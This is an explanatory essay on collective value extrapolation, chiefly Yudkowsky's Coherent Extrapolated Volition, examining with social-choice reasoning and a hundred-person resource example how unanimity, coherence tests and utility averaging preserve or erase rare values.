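# How rules for combining people's extrapolated values erase or preserve rare ones

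## What is collective value extrapolation, and when does a rare value survive it?

Collective value extrapolation is a proposed way of deciding what a very powerful agent, usually an artificial superintelligence, should do on behalf of many people. The agent would work out what each person would want after learning more and thinking longer, and combine the answers into a single guide for its actions, instead of simply doing what people ask for today. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under this proposal, usually called CEV, a superintelligence would act on humankind's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree.

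A few people hold values that almost nobody else shares, and presumably some of them would keep those values after any amount of learning and reflection. Whether these values survive depends heavily on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or division of resources. Candidates include acting only on what people agree on, averaging everyone's preferences, bargaining, a parliament of delegates, and giving each person a domain or a share of resources to run alone. Depending on the rule, the same preferences can produce a future with no trace of the rare values or one with a place reserved for them.

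### What one person would want

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said but has hardly helped him, because he wanted box A only for the diamond. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he is asking for box A.

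The box case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an everyday parallel in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. Harder cases involve new arguments or better self-understanding, and the answer can end up far from anything the person would say now. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". At short distance, people would readily agree with their extrapolated volition once somebody explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

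Extrapolation can also remove wishes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation and his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation. In a milder example from Arbital, a man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In another, a campaigner for a ban on green shoes who is convinced her motives are good might drop the campaign on seeing how much of it came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

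Extrapolation therefore removes many unusual wishes before people's values are combined. If such a wish rests on a factual mistake, or on a resentment its holder would disown, the holder's own better judgement rules it out, whatever the majority wants. No aggregation rule could bring it back, and it is hard to see why one should.

A value that is rare today can also become common after extrapolation. One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, Samantha Atkins, asked whether the best vision of the future might belong to a rare individual, and might be one that most people would accept once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation tries to estimate what most people would decide if they were wiser. Such a vision needs no special protection, because most people would share it after extrapolation. What follows concerns idiosyncratic values that a small minority, perhaps a single person,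 still holds after extrapolation.

### Would any disagreement be left?

If extrapolation led everyone to the same values, there would be nothing to combine. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect some convergence. Many disputes rest on different guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems that more thought would solve, or impulses that people would rather not have. But he insists that nothing in the procedure forces people to agree, and he accepts that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

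Moral philosophy has a similar problem. Ideal-advisor theories in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, hold that moral facts consist in what idealised advisors would prefer. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) uses a version in which the advisors are rational, well informed and impartial. A theory with more than one advisor has to show that they would all rank the options alike, or explain what the moral facts are when they don't. Adler, a legal scholar, treats this as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective ones. He remarks that metaethicists had never discussed it at length.

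Michael Smith, one of the philosophers Adler examines, argues that fully rational people with the same information would want the same things. On Smith's account, a fully rational person has only desires that can be justified in a way other people could also recognise as a justification. If two such people wanted different things, at least one of them would have a desire he could not justify to the other. Adler answers with two people, one who prefers Renaissance painting and one who prefers modern painting. Each explains the preference by deep aesthetic values held since childhood. They know everything about each other and understand each other's explanations, but they still disagree. Smith's conclusion follows only if a justification may not mention whose values are in play, and Adler finds no such restriction in the ordinary notion of rationality, which requires a person's preferences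 to be coherent. Impartiality does not remove the disagreement either. Adler's other character, Sarah, sets aside her own position in society and still favours much higher income taxes, because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held.

Adler allows that somebody could reasonably side with Smith, but a design for the whole future can't rely on a contested thesis about rationality. Adler finds it hard to believe that any idealised advisor would prefer the torture of more babies to the torture of fewer, but much easier to believe that advisors would disagree about how to rank a physical injury, a serious loss of liberty and a period of pain. The painting case suggests that tastes and attachments from one particular upbringing are the least likely to converge, and rare values usually consist of these.

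### Two steps that overlap

The collective version first extrapolates each person's values, then combines the results. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separates "measurement", which finds out what each individual's values are, from "aggregation", which merges them. The decision about whose values count, which he calls "standing", comes before both. Baum's main point is that the designers have to settle all three at the outset and cannot leave them to the AI, because even a process that can revise its own rules does so in a way that depends on the rules it began with. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

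Seth Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view to discover, only different aggregates under different rules, so combining people's values is not an engineering problem. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) similarly describe the choice of an aggregation procedure as a normative decision for AI systems that learn from many people's preferences. For example, two designers could agree about every fact of human psychology and still choose rules that treat the holder of a rare value very differently.

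The two steps are not fully separate in Yudkowsky's proposal. His formula imagines people who know more, think faster and "had grown up farther together". He wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, rather than model who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He wants this partly for realism and partly because he thinks social forces help make people nicer. What one person ends up wanting therefore depends on who else is in the extrapolation. A solitary conviction might fade over simulated decades of conversation with people who find it baffling, or it might spread. In either case, something like aggregation has already happened within the first step without an explicit rule, so anyone who cares about rare values has reason to ask how much conformity the process introduces.

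Approximation can also erase rare values early. Yudkowsky describes a detailed model of every mind, but only as the ideal that a real system would approximate. He suspects that most fine details of individuals would only add unpredictability, or would not fit with the rest of humanity well enough to matter. He also thinks it may be easier to predict a population than a person, and imagines a system 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition. An error of two percentage points either way matters little for a large majority, but it would hide a value held by one person in a hundred.

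From here on, this report assumes that the first step has found everyone's extrapolated values, including the rare ones, and that only combining them remains.

### Utility, Pareto efficiency and consistency

Comparing rules takes a little vocabulary from economics.

A person's utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies that person's preferences. The utility of an uncertain outcome is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky warns that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so they are bound to misdescribe people to some degree. Most of the rules at issue are still stated in terms of utility.

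An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weakest Pareto principle, which Adler calls weak Pareto, requires the collective ranking to put one option above another if everyone strictly prefers it. Strong Pareto requires the same when at least one person strictly prefers the option and nobody prefers the alternative. These requirements are modest. An outcome in which one person gets everything can be Pareto efficient, because any change would make that person worse off.

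A rule is consistent if all of its choices could come from one stable ranking of outcomes and lotteries. Arbital describes an inconsistent person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the toppings fits those preferences. If this person would pay a few pence for each swap to a preferred slice, three swaps would leave them with the original slice and less money.

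Real people sometimes behave like this. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, one contributor points out that losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please, and that experimenters can use this to produce circular preferences in the laboratory. On that view, extrapolating even one person's values requires converting inconsistent evaluations into consistent ones.

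Cleaning up each individual does not guarantee a consistent group, though. Take three diners, each with a perfectly orderly ranking:

- onions, then pineapple, then mushrooms;
- pineapple, then mushrooms, then onions;
- mushrooms, then onions, then pineapple.

If the three people vote on the toppings two at a time, onions beat pineapple by two votes to one, pineapple beats mushrooms by two to one, and mushrooms beat onions by two to one. The majority then has the same circular preference as Arbital's confused diner, although none of the voters does. An aggregation rule can therefore produce incoherent group preferences even when each person's preferences are coherent.

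### Kinds of rare value

Rare values differ in ways that matter more to their prospects than how strange they are.

Some values are self-regarding, meaning that they concern the holder's own life or surroundings, such as wanting to wear green shoes. Others are world-directed and concern how other people live or how the whole world is, such as wanting nobody to wear green shoes. Suppose that a campaigner against green shoes, unlike the campaigner in Arbital's article, holds this conviction without bitterness, and that it survives extrapolation intact. A commenter on Arbital's article relies heavily on the distinction, granting that a vast increase in wealth might remove conflict over the future insofar as people just want happy, normal lives. But many people have preferences about the world at large, and realising any of these takes resources that could have gone to realising another. World-directed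 values also cause problems for rules that give each person a private domain, a difficulty that Amartya Sen's liberal paradox states as a theorem.

Values also differ in how much other people have to give up to satisfy them. Keeping a diary by hand takes some paper, while living alone on a planet takes a whole planet. How much others give up depends on how much there is to go round and how badly they want it. Arbital's article mentions a small group strongly opposed to harming animals. Their value is world-directed and has a very wide reach, but others may not have to give up much to satisfy it, since the article supposes that after superintelligence most people would get little out of hurting animals.

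Finally, a rare value may be compatible with what other people want or in rivalry with it. A woman who wants to hear a dead language spoken again in her own village doesn't stop anyone else from getting what they want. Rivalry is mild when people compete for a resource they can divide, as when one person wants land for an orchard and another wants the same land for a racetrack. It is severe when one person wants to wear green shoes and another wants nobody to wear them, because satisfying one of them means denying the other.

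The distinctions cut across one another, as a few cases show.

| Rare value | What it concerns | Cost to others in resources | Relation to other people's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing green shoes | Holder's own life | Very small | Compatible with nearly all |
| Living alone on a planet | Holder's own life | Very large | Competes for resources |
| A ban on green shoes | Everyone's lives | Very small | Directly opposed to the wearers' |
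| No harm to animals anywhere | The whole world | Small, if few people gain from the harm | Opposed to a few strong interests, perhaps |
| Every reachable star made into one sculpture | The whole world | Nearly everything | Competes with almost everyone |

The ban on green shoes is the awkward case, because no amount of wealth makes room for both the ban and the shoes. An argument from abundance seems to cover the ban only because the ban uses almost no resources.

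### What counts as survival

People who ask whether a rare value would "survive" may have any of three things in mind.

The least demanding form of survival is being left alone. The rule takes no action against the value, and its holder may go on pursuing it with whatever means they have. Arbital gives pizza toppings as an example of something a superintelligence should not meddle with, because people's tastes in them differ so widely. Being left alone is all the wearer of green shoes needs. It does almost nothing for the opponent of animal suffering, since she could already avoid meat herself and the animals are no better off. It also does little for anyone whose project needs resources that the rule has assigned elsewhere.

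Under a stricter standard, which this report will use, a rare value survives a rule if it has some effect on the outcome. The test is to run the rule twice, once with the holder's actual values and once with the rare value deleted, so that the holder no longer cares either way. If the results never differ, the value has had no effect. This standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. A rule meets it by setting aside a single grain of sand for the would-be sculptor. A rule also meets it by letting one person's rare value dictate the whole future, which nobody would call a success at combining people's values.

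Under the third standard, a value survives proportionally if its effect matches its holders' share of the population. Holders who make up one per cent of the population would direct one per cent of a divisible resource. If the resource cannot be divided, the nearest equivalent might be a one per cent chance of getting their way, or getting their way in one out of a hundred comparable disputes.

Proportionality assumes that people count equally. Adler's framework includes this assumption as "anonymity", meaning that the moral facts would stay the same if two advisors swapped preferences. Yudkowsky also leans toward equal weights, and strongly dislikes the suggestion of giving wiser or kinder people more weight, which he sees as close to disenfranchisement. Even with equal weights, a proportional effect is not always the natural thing to want. The diarist is fully satisfied with far less than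 a hundredth of the world's resources. It is also unclear what a proportional share of a ban on green shoes would be, since banning one pair in every hundred would annoy the wearers and hardly please the campaigner.

### A hundred people and one stock of resources

A small numerical example lets us compare the rules on equal terms. A hundred people share one stock of resources, which they can divide in any proportions among three uses. After extrapolation, ninety people favour use A, nine favour use B, and one favours use C. The fractions of the stock that go to these uses are *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* is at most 1. Each person's utility is the fraction that goes to their favoured use.

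| People | Favoured use | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A | *a* |
| 9 | B | *b* |
| 1 | C | *c* |

Each person's utility is the share of the stock that goes to the use they support, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. If 60 per cent goes to A, 30 per cent to B and 10 per cent to C, each supporter of A has a utility of 0.6, each supporter of B has 0.3, and the lone supporter of C has 0.1. Using the same scale for everyone assumes a particular way of comparing different people's satisfaction, and some rules depend on that assumption.

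Utility rises linearly with the fraction of the stock, so everyone always wants more, and fully satisfying the value behind C would take the entire stock. Linear utility also makes everyone indifferent to risk. Half the stock for certain has a utility of 0.5, and a coin toss for all or nothing has the same expected utility.

The uses compete for resources, but nobody objects to anyone else's use in itself. The supporter of C only regrets the resources that go to A. The example therefore leaves out direct opposition of the green-shoes kind, as well as compatible values that need few resources, which most rules can easily accommodate. It covers the case in between, where resources can be shared but any share given to one use leaves less for the others.

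Pareto efficiency rules out very little here. Leaving a tenth of the stock idle is inefficient, because that tenth could go to somebody's favoured use without making anyone worse off. But every division that uses the whole stock is efficient, since more for one use always means less for another. That includes giving everything to A, or everything to C for the sake of one person. Any protection for C must therefore come from some other feature of a rule.

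The standards of survival also apply here. C has some effect if the stock would have been divided differently had C's supporter not cared how it was used. C survives proportionally if *c* is 0.01. The standard of being left alone means little in this setting, because the shared stock is all there is.

A variant adds a fourth use, a hybrid that nobody ranks first but everybody rates at 0.8 of their favourite. If a fraction *h* of the stock goes to the hybrid, a supporter of A has a utility of *a* + 0.8*h*, and likewise for the supporters of B and C. The hybrid changes which divisions are efficient. Splitting the stock equally between A and B gives their supporters 0.5 each and the supporter of C nothing, whereas putting all of it into the hybrid gives all hundred people 0.8, including the supporter of C, even though none of the stock goes to C.

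## Does acting only on what everyone agrees on erase rare values?

The most cautious way to combine many people's values is to act only where all of them agree. The pure form of this rule, strict intersection, ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. The weak Pareto principle requires a collective ranking to follow unanimous preferences, and strict intersection adds no rankings beyond those.

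The rule can't produce a circular preference like that of the three diners, because if everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers X to Y and Y to Z, everyone also prefers X to Z. It also never ranks one option above another against anyone's wishes, so even someone with a very unusual value has the same veto as everyone else. But it can't rank any of the diners' toppings, because the diners disagree about every pair.

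### How agreement shrinks

The group's ranking includes only unanimous preferences, so a new member can remove a preference by not sharing it but can never add one. If people chose between X and Y by tossing coins, ten of them would all agree once in 512 tries, and twenty about once in half a million.

Coin tosses are too pessimistic a model, since people have a great deal in common. Suppose instead that each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of preferring X. A hundred such people would all prefer X about nine times in ten, a thousand a little over a third of the time, and ten thousand about once in 22,000 tries. Among eight billion people, a preference with 99.9 per cent support still has eight million dissenters. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of dissenting would have to be less than one in eleven billion.

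Acting only on what everyone agrees on is most likely to preserve means that serve almost any end. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, lists accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and compares them to the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, things people want whatever else they want. The diarist and the would-be sculptor of stars both do better with accurate information and predictable rules. But *Position* makes these requirements a fixed floor rather than basing them on agreement, partly because idealised people might favour some benevolent deception. Even if everyone shares these requirements, they settle very little about which other values people get to pursue.

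Agreement on ends is harder to reach. In a post titled *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. From their ideologies, we could predict little about whether they are polite or compassionate in daily life, more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. A universe that was paradise for one of them would usually be hell for the others. Armstrong concludes that agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates, and he would rather combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, similarly declines to assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

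A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that people with very different ideals can still compromise on a joint plan, and that they have done so more and more over history. That may well be right, but strict intersection can't choose a compromise. In the example of a hundred people and one stock of resources, everyone prefers a division that gives something to each use over leaving the whole stock idle, so the rule ranks total waste last. But the divisions that use the whole stock are all Pareto efficient, and the rule ranks none of them above another. An agent that may act only on unanimous preferences therefore has no reason to put any particular part of the stock into A, B or C. It leaves the whole stock idle, which the rule ranks last, and everyone ends up with a utility of 0.

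C has no effect under strict intersection, but neither does A, which has ninety supporters. The rule erases rare values only because it erases every value that not everyone holds.

The hybrid use helps somewhat, because it makes possible some changes that everyone prefers. Dividing in exact proportion to numbers puts 90 per cent into A, 9 into B and 1 into C. Putting 60 per cent into A and 40 per cent into the hybrid instead gives A's supporters 0.92 rather than 0.9, and gives everyone else 0.32 rather than 0.09 or 0.01. All hundred people, including the supporter of C, prefer this mixture, so strict intersection ranks it higher. But strict intersection still can't choose between the mixture and putting everything into the hybrid, because A's supporters prefer the mixture and the other ten prefer the hybrid alone.

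### Counting strength as well as numbers

Yudkowsky's 2004 text treats agreement, which it calls coherence, as a matter of degree, and he never asked for unanimity. Coherence depends partly on how firmly each person's extrapolated volition points in one direction. Spread measures how unpredictable the volition is. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, with no way to predict it more precisely. Muddle measures how much the volition contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance, as before, measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self.

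Agreement rises as more people actively share a wish, and as they hold it with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively oppose the wish, though muddled opposition counts for less. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60 per cent.

He offers no formula. If weight were simply numbers multiplied by strength, each person in the 10 per cent would have to count six times as much as each person in the 60 per cent for the two sides to balance. Each person in a group of 1 per cent would have to count sixty times as much, and a single person among eight billion nearly five billion times as much. Strength can therefore preserve the values of a sizeable minority, but hardly those of one person, unless nobody else cares much either way.

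Yudkowsky also wants the test to make it easier to counter agreement than to create it, and easier to prevent things than to bring them about. In his view, steering humanity into a narrow part of the space of possible futures takes a great deal of agreement, much more than steering it away from one. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't". If there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, he sees little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

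Acting only on what everyone agrees on treats rare values very unequally. Turning every reachable star into one sculpture is an extremely specific outcome, so it would need nearly everybody's support. A few people who strongly object to one particular horror have a much better chance of preventing it. Arbital holds that the small group opposed to harming animals should be decisive because most people would gain so little from the harm, though the argument relies partly on a model in which delegates bargain in a parliament.

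The asymmetry helps the campaigner for a ban on green shoes less than she might hope, even though a ban prevents something. Futures in which at least somebody wears green shoes make up a very wide slice, and ruling out a wide slice takes more agreement. Measuring slices is better than asking whether a proposal prevents something, because any ban can also be described as promoting a world without the banned thing, and the answer would then depend largely on wording. But this approach requires a way to measure the width of a slice of the future, which the 2004 text doesn't provide.

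Everyone in the running example cares equally strongly, so only the split of ninety people to ten matters. The agent may count 90 per cent as enough agreement and put the whole stock into A, or it may not and leave the stock alone, but C gets nothing in either case.

### The wishes that nobody else has

Many rare values have no opponents but also no supporters beyond their holders, so a test that requires active agreement gives them very little. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and suspects that most fine details of individuals would not fit with the rest of humanity well enough to matter. He also guesses that people would want CEV to satisfice, or settle for a good enough result, and provide something like emergency first aid for civilisation. The result would suit a statistical aggregate and might not match any actual person's best decision. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played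 a role in it, but he guesses that CEV could work without that.

The procedure might also favor agreement before it combines anyone's values. If one reasonable way of extrapolating people produces no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the designers try another, such as extrapolating further or evaluating things in a different order. He would allow only a few variations, rule out forcing agreement where none exists, and have a person check at the end that the answer makes sense. But because the designers would be searching only for agreement, if they had two equally reasonable extrapolations, they would have a reason to stop at the one in which an unusual conviction fades rather than the one in which it persists.

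The earlier answer to Samantha Atkins's question about a rare individual's vision was that most people would come to share a truly better vision once they were wiser. The question is harder if they wouldn't. Yudkowsky asks how the system could know that a vision is better except by consulting people's own judgement. He argues that a majority would have to decide how to judge wisdom before anyone could give the wise more weight, and that programmers who wrote in their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy. He adds that if our best people might not be good enough, we would need to extrapolate them further, and asks why we wouldn't then extrapolate everyone.

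This is a convincing argument against putting self-appointed sages in charge. But it shows only that nobody has a neutral way to identify the rare vision, not that the vision is worse. A rule that set aside something for every vision would not need to identify the rare one.

### Being left alone with your pizza

The main defence of acting only on agreement is that disagreement needn't hurt anyone. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, a well-designed AI should ignore the question and let them get on with their lives. Arbital contrasts differing preferences about pizza toppings with a wish that nearly everyone shares, not to be eaten by paperclip maximisers (AIs that turn everything into paperclips). The AI would act on the shared wish and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

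This is a good answer for pizza and for other tastes that cost little and affect only the person who has them, such as keeping a diary by hand or wearing green shoes. An agent that tried to work out the best pizza topping for everyone would only do harm.

Acting only on what everyone agrees on is much worse for someone who needs active help. Suppose the woman who wants to hear a dead language in her village needs a superintelligence to reconstruct it, because all records of it are lost. Nobody objects, but hardly anyone else wants it, so the agent has no agreement to act on. Relaxing the rule to count the absence of objections as agreement would help her only if the reconstruction used nothing that anyone else wanted. Anyone who even slightly preferred to use the same machinery for something else would object.

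Scarce resources are a harder case still, because someone will get them even if the agent doesn't act. If the agent takes no view on who gets an uninhabited planet, the planet goes to whoever reaches it first or can keep others away, which is a rule nobody chose for its fairness. People who were rich or well armed when the agent started would do best, and the person who hoped to live there alone would probably do badly.

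When a choice can't be avoided, Arbital recommends more than leaving people alone. In its example, two people ask you for juice and you can bring only one kind. It recommends looking for a kind both like or, failing that, one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and to "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. That is sensible, but it settles the choice by chance rather than by agreement. The same article remarks that one could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like. In that case the agreement is about feeding people, and their differing tastes matter only when someone makes the pizza. This suggests that looking for agreement at a more general level is a more promising way to protect rare values.

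### Could people agree to tolerate one another?

People who disagree about shoes might still agree that everyone should choose their own. If that norm had enough support, the agent could enforce it, and rare self-regarding values would survive even if no one else shared them.

Yudkowsky pictures a good outcome much like this. He hopes extrapolated humanity would choose a small set of background rules instead of managing every detail of individual lives. The rules would work like laws of nature and be few enough for people to learn. Arbital gives a reason to think people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about results. In its example, one scientist believes an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another believes it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a figure halfway between would please neither, but both could accept an AI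 that works out the mass from evidence.

The comparison has a weakness because, as Arbital partly concedes, such agreement is easier while nobody knows the answer. A person who doesn't know which of his tastes will turn out to be unpopular has a selfish reason to support tolerance. Extrapolation removes that reason, since extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, including who is in the majority. They would then agree on tolerance only if they actually valued it.

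Some people would not accept the norm of tolerance. The campaigner against green shoes rejects it as it applies to shoes, and under strict intersection her dissent alone keeps it out of the ranking. CEV's softer test could override her if support for the norm were broad and strong. But her own rare value would then lose to the norm that protects other rare values, because tolerance favours values about one's own life over values about the world.

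That sounds acceptable when the value is a dislike of shoes. Yudkowsky describes a much darker case, in which only 20 per cent of people care about fairness. The others support a rule that anyone may do as they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Among the voters, only the 20 per cent lose anything by this rule, and it passes. A norm of letting people pursue their own tastes thus defeats a minority whose value concerns what happens to others.

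If people don't agree on such a norm, acting only on agreement doesn't protect minorities from their neighbours. Suppose 80 per cent of people want to kill the other 20 per cent for their land, and still want to after extrapolation. Under strict intersection the agent has no mandate to kill anyone, but it also has no mandate to stop the killers, because they dissent. Under the softer test the victims' strong, clear opposition might be enough to stop the killing, though a determined enough majority might still prevail. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

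He hopes that love will do better than hatred when people's wishes are combined. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel each other out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes add up. This is less comforting for very small groups, because hatreds cancel when the two sides have roughly equal weight. If nearly everyone despised the same handful of people, those wishes would add up too.

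Yudkowsky refuses to write in a list of rights because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong, and because a majority that wants inalienable rights can add them later. The second argument depends on a collective starting point being reversible. In the meantime, the remaining safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome and may approve or stop it, but not edit it.

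### When a few can stop everyone

A rule that requires agreement can also fail by letting a rare value override a common one. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of people want an end to ageing, and the rest believe that nobody should live beyond a natural span. Under strict intersection, the minority's world-directed value wins completely. Eight million people would keep all eight billion ageing, and a single objector could do the same. The rule therefore gives rare values that favour the world as it is an enormous advantage over rare values that would change it.

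CEV's softer test reduces a small minority's power to block agreement but doesn't remove it. The minority must now object strongly and clearly, but countering agreement is still easier than creating it. While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky saw that rules demanding broad agreement create inertia, and that people who have to compromise about how to stop compromising can hardly ever stop. He therefore partly withdrew the test, making it a guess about how a pleasant future might run. It would be included in the initial design only if moving to better rules didn't require "unrealistic unanimity". He also suggested that a sufficiently strong win might require rewriting the initial design entirely, without anything like a political compromise.

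This deals with the eight million, but it also exposes everyone else in a small minority. A majority strong enough to replace the rules can also replace the part that gave weight to strong minorities. A high threshold for agreement lets small groups block nearly anything, while a low one lets large groups override nearly anyone. No threshold gives the supporter of C one per cent of the stock.

Arbital proposes a veto for one minority, the people who contributed to building the AI. Their own extrapolated volition, weighted by contribution, would be used to approve or reject the result for everyone. If the result were rejected, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had the power. After a second rejection, the AI would shut down safely, and people would rethink their plans or turn to a fallback agreed in advance.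 The proposal guards against a future in which a callous majority keeps artificial people as slaves. But only the few people who helped build the AI get this veto, so a rare value held by anyone else has no comparable protection.

### Gaps and holdouts

Strict intersection never ranks outcomes in a circle, but it leaves most pairs unranked, and an agent that treats unranked options as interchangeable can still end up with an outcome everyone considers worse. Suppose the stock is divided 60 per cent to A, 30 to B and 10 to C. The agent swaps this for 20, 20 and 60, then for 50, 25 and 5, which leaves a fifth of the stock idle. The rule forbids neither swap, because C's supporter gains from the first and loses from the second, while the reverse is true for everyone else. But A, B and C all end up with less than they had at the start, so all hundred people prefer the original division.

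The agent could avoid this by remembering what it had given up and refusing anything ranked lower. But its choices would then depend on its history as well as its options, so they wouldn't come from one stable ranking. To be fully consistent, it has to fill the gaps with a complete ranking. Strict intersection can't provide that ranking, and how much C gets depends on the method used to fill the gaps.

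Requiring less than unanimity fills some gaps but allows circular preferences again. If agreement depended only on how many people agreed, and two thirds were enough, the three diners would produce their circular preference again. In a circle of *k* options, a person with a consistent ranking can support at most *k* − 1 of the *k* steps, so average support for the steps is at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. Ruling out circles of three options therefore takes a threshold above two thirds, and ruling out circles of a hundred takes one above 99 per cent. With enough options, only a threshold close to unanimity rules out every circle, and a threshold that high brings back the gaps.

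The rule is also easy to exploit if it relies on what people report. Suppose the stock stays idle until everyone accepts a division. C's supporter announces that anything less than half for C is no better to him than nothing. If the others believe him, their only alternative to accepting is to get nothing, so half the stock goes to one person's project. If a supporter of B likewise insists on more than half for B, no division satisfies both, and everyone gets nothing. A side therefore gains by refusing to compromise as long as no other side does the same, and reasonable people do worst.

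A superintelligence that read people's values directly might not be deceived by a false announcement. Sincerely stubborn people would still have more influence under CEV's test, which gives more weight to strong emotions and settled philosophies than to mild or muddled ones. Yudkowsky hopes that his choices would affect his extrapolated vote only in ways too obscure to tempt him to manipulate it. Someone who hardened his views as a tactic might disown them on reflection, so extrapolation could remove some of that stubbornness. A genuine fanatic would keep his extra weight, because he didn't adopt his views as a tactic.

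## What happens to rare values when everyone's preferences are averaged?

Acting only on what everyone agrees on gets stuck because somebody objects to every division of the stock. Averaging gets round the objections by adding up everyone's utility and choosing the outcome with the largest total, whoever happens to lose by it. In its general form, the rule maximises a weighted sum,

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

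where *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is a fixed weight that sets how much it counts. If the weights are equal and the population is fixed, the outcome with the largest sum also has the highest average.

Averaging gives every outcome a numerical total, so it can compare any two outcomes and its ranking never contains a cycle. It ranks lotteries by their average totals, so it is fully consistent, and with positive weights it is also Pareto efficient.

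Some rare values do better under averaging than under a rule that requires agreement. The woman who wants to hear a dead language in her village gets her reconstruction if she cares about it more than everyone else combined cares about the other uses of the machinery. Holdouts also lose their veto. If one person in a thousand opposes ending ageing, each objector would have to care 999 times as much as each supporter to block it.

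### The largest group takes everything

With equal weights, the total in the running example is 90*a* + 9*b* + *c*. Each hundredth of the stock adds 0.9 to the total if it goes to A, 0.09 if to B and 0.01 if to C. These gains stay the same however much A already has, so the total is highest when A gets the whole stock. That total is 90, whereas dividing the stock in proportion to group size would give 81.82.

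C doesn't survive, because the result would be the same if its one supporter stopped caring about it. B, with nine supporters, doesn't survive either, and a group of 49 people facing a group of 51 would do no better. Even if the hundred people had a hundred separate stocks to divide, averaging would give all of them to A, while a proportional rule might give one to C.

Adjusting the weights here can't make a compromise, such as giving C one per cent of the stock, better than every other division. C gets nothing if its supporter counts for less than ninety times as much as each supporter of A, and everything if its supporter counts for more than that. At exactly ninety times, A and C tie, and the rule ranks every division of the stock between them equally.

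The hybrid use helps C only if people rate it highly enough. At the original rating of 0.8, putting the whole stock into the hybrid gives a total of 80, so everything still goes to A, which totals 90. If everyone rated the hybrid at 0.95, its total would be 95 and everything would go to it. C's supporter would then be nearly as well off as if she had controlled the whole stock herself.

The winner switches from A to the hybrid at a rating of 0.9, and near that point a single person can decide the outcome. At 0.905 the hybrid beats A by 90.5 to 90, but without C's supporter it would lose by about 89.6 to 90. Her value is decisive only because the other ninety-nine people, taken together, already came close to favoring the hybrid.

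### Diminishing returns and private shares

Unlike the linear values in the running example, most tastes have diminishing returns, and many concern things that people can have separately. Suppose each person gets a private share *x* of the resources and derives utility √(*kx*) from it, where *k* measures how easily their taste is satisfied. Someone with a tenth of the usual *k* needs ten times the usual resources to be equally satisfied.

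The gain from a little more is then ½√(*k*/*x*) per unit, which falls as the share grows. If one person's gain were higher than another's, moving resources to that person would raise the total, so the best division makes everyone's gain equal. *k*/*x* is then the same for everyone, which means shares are proportional to *k*. A taste that needs ten times the resources for the same satisfaction gets a tenth of the usual share.

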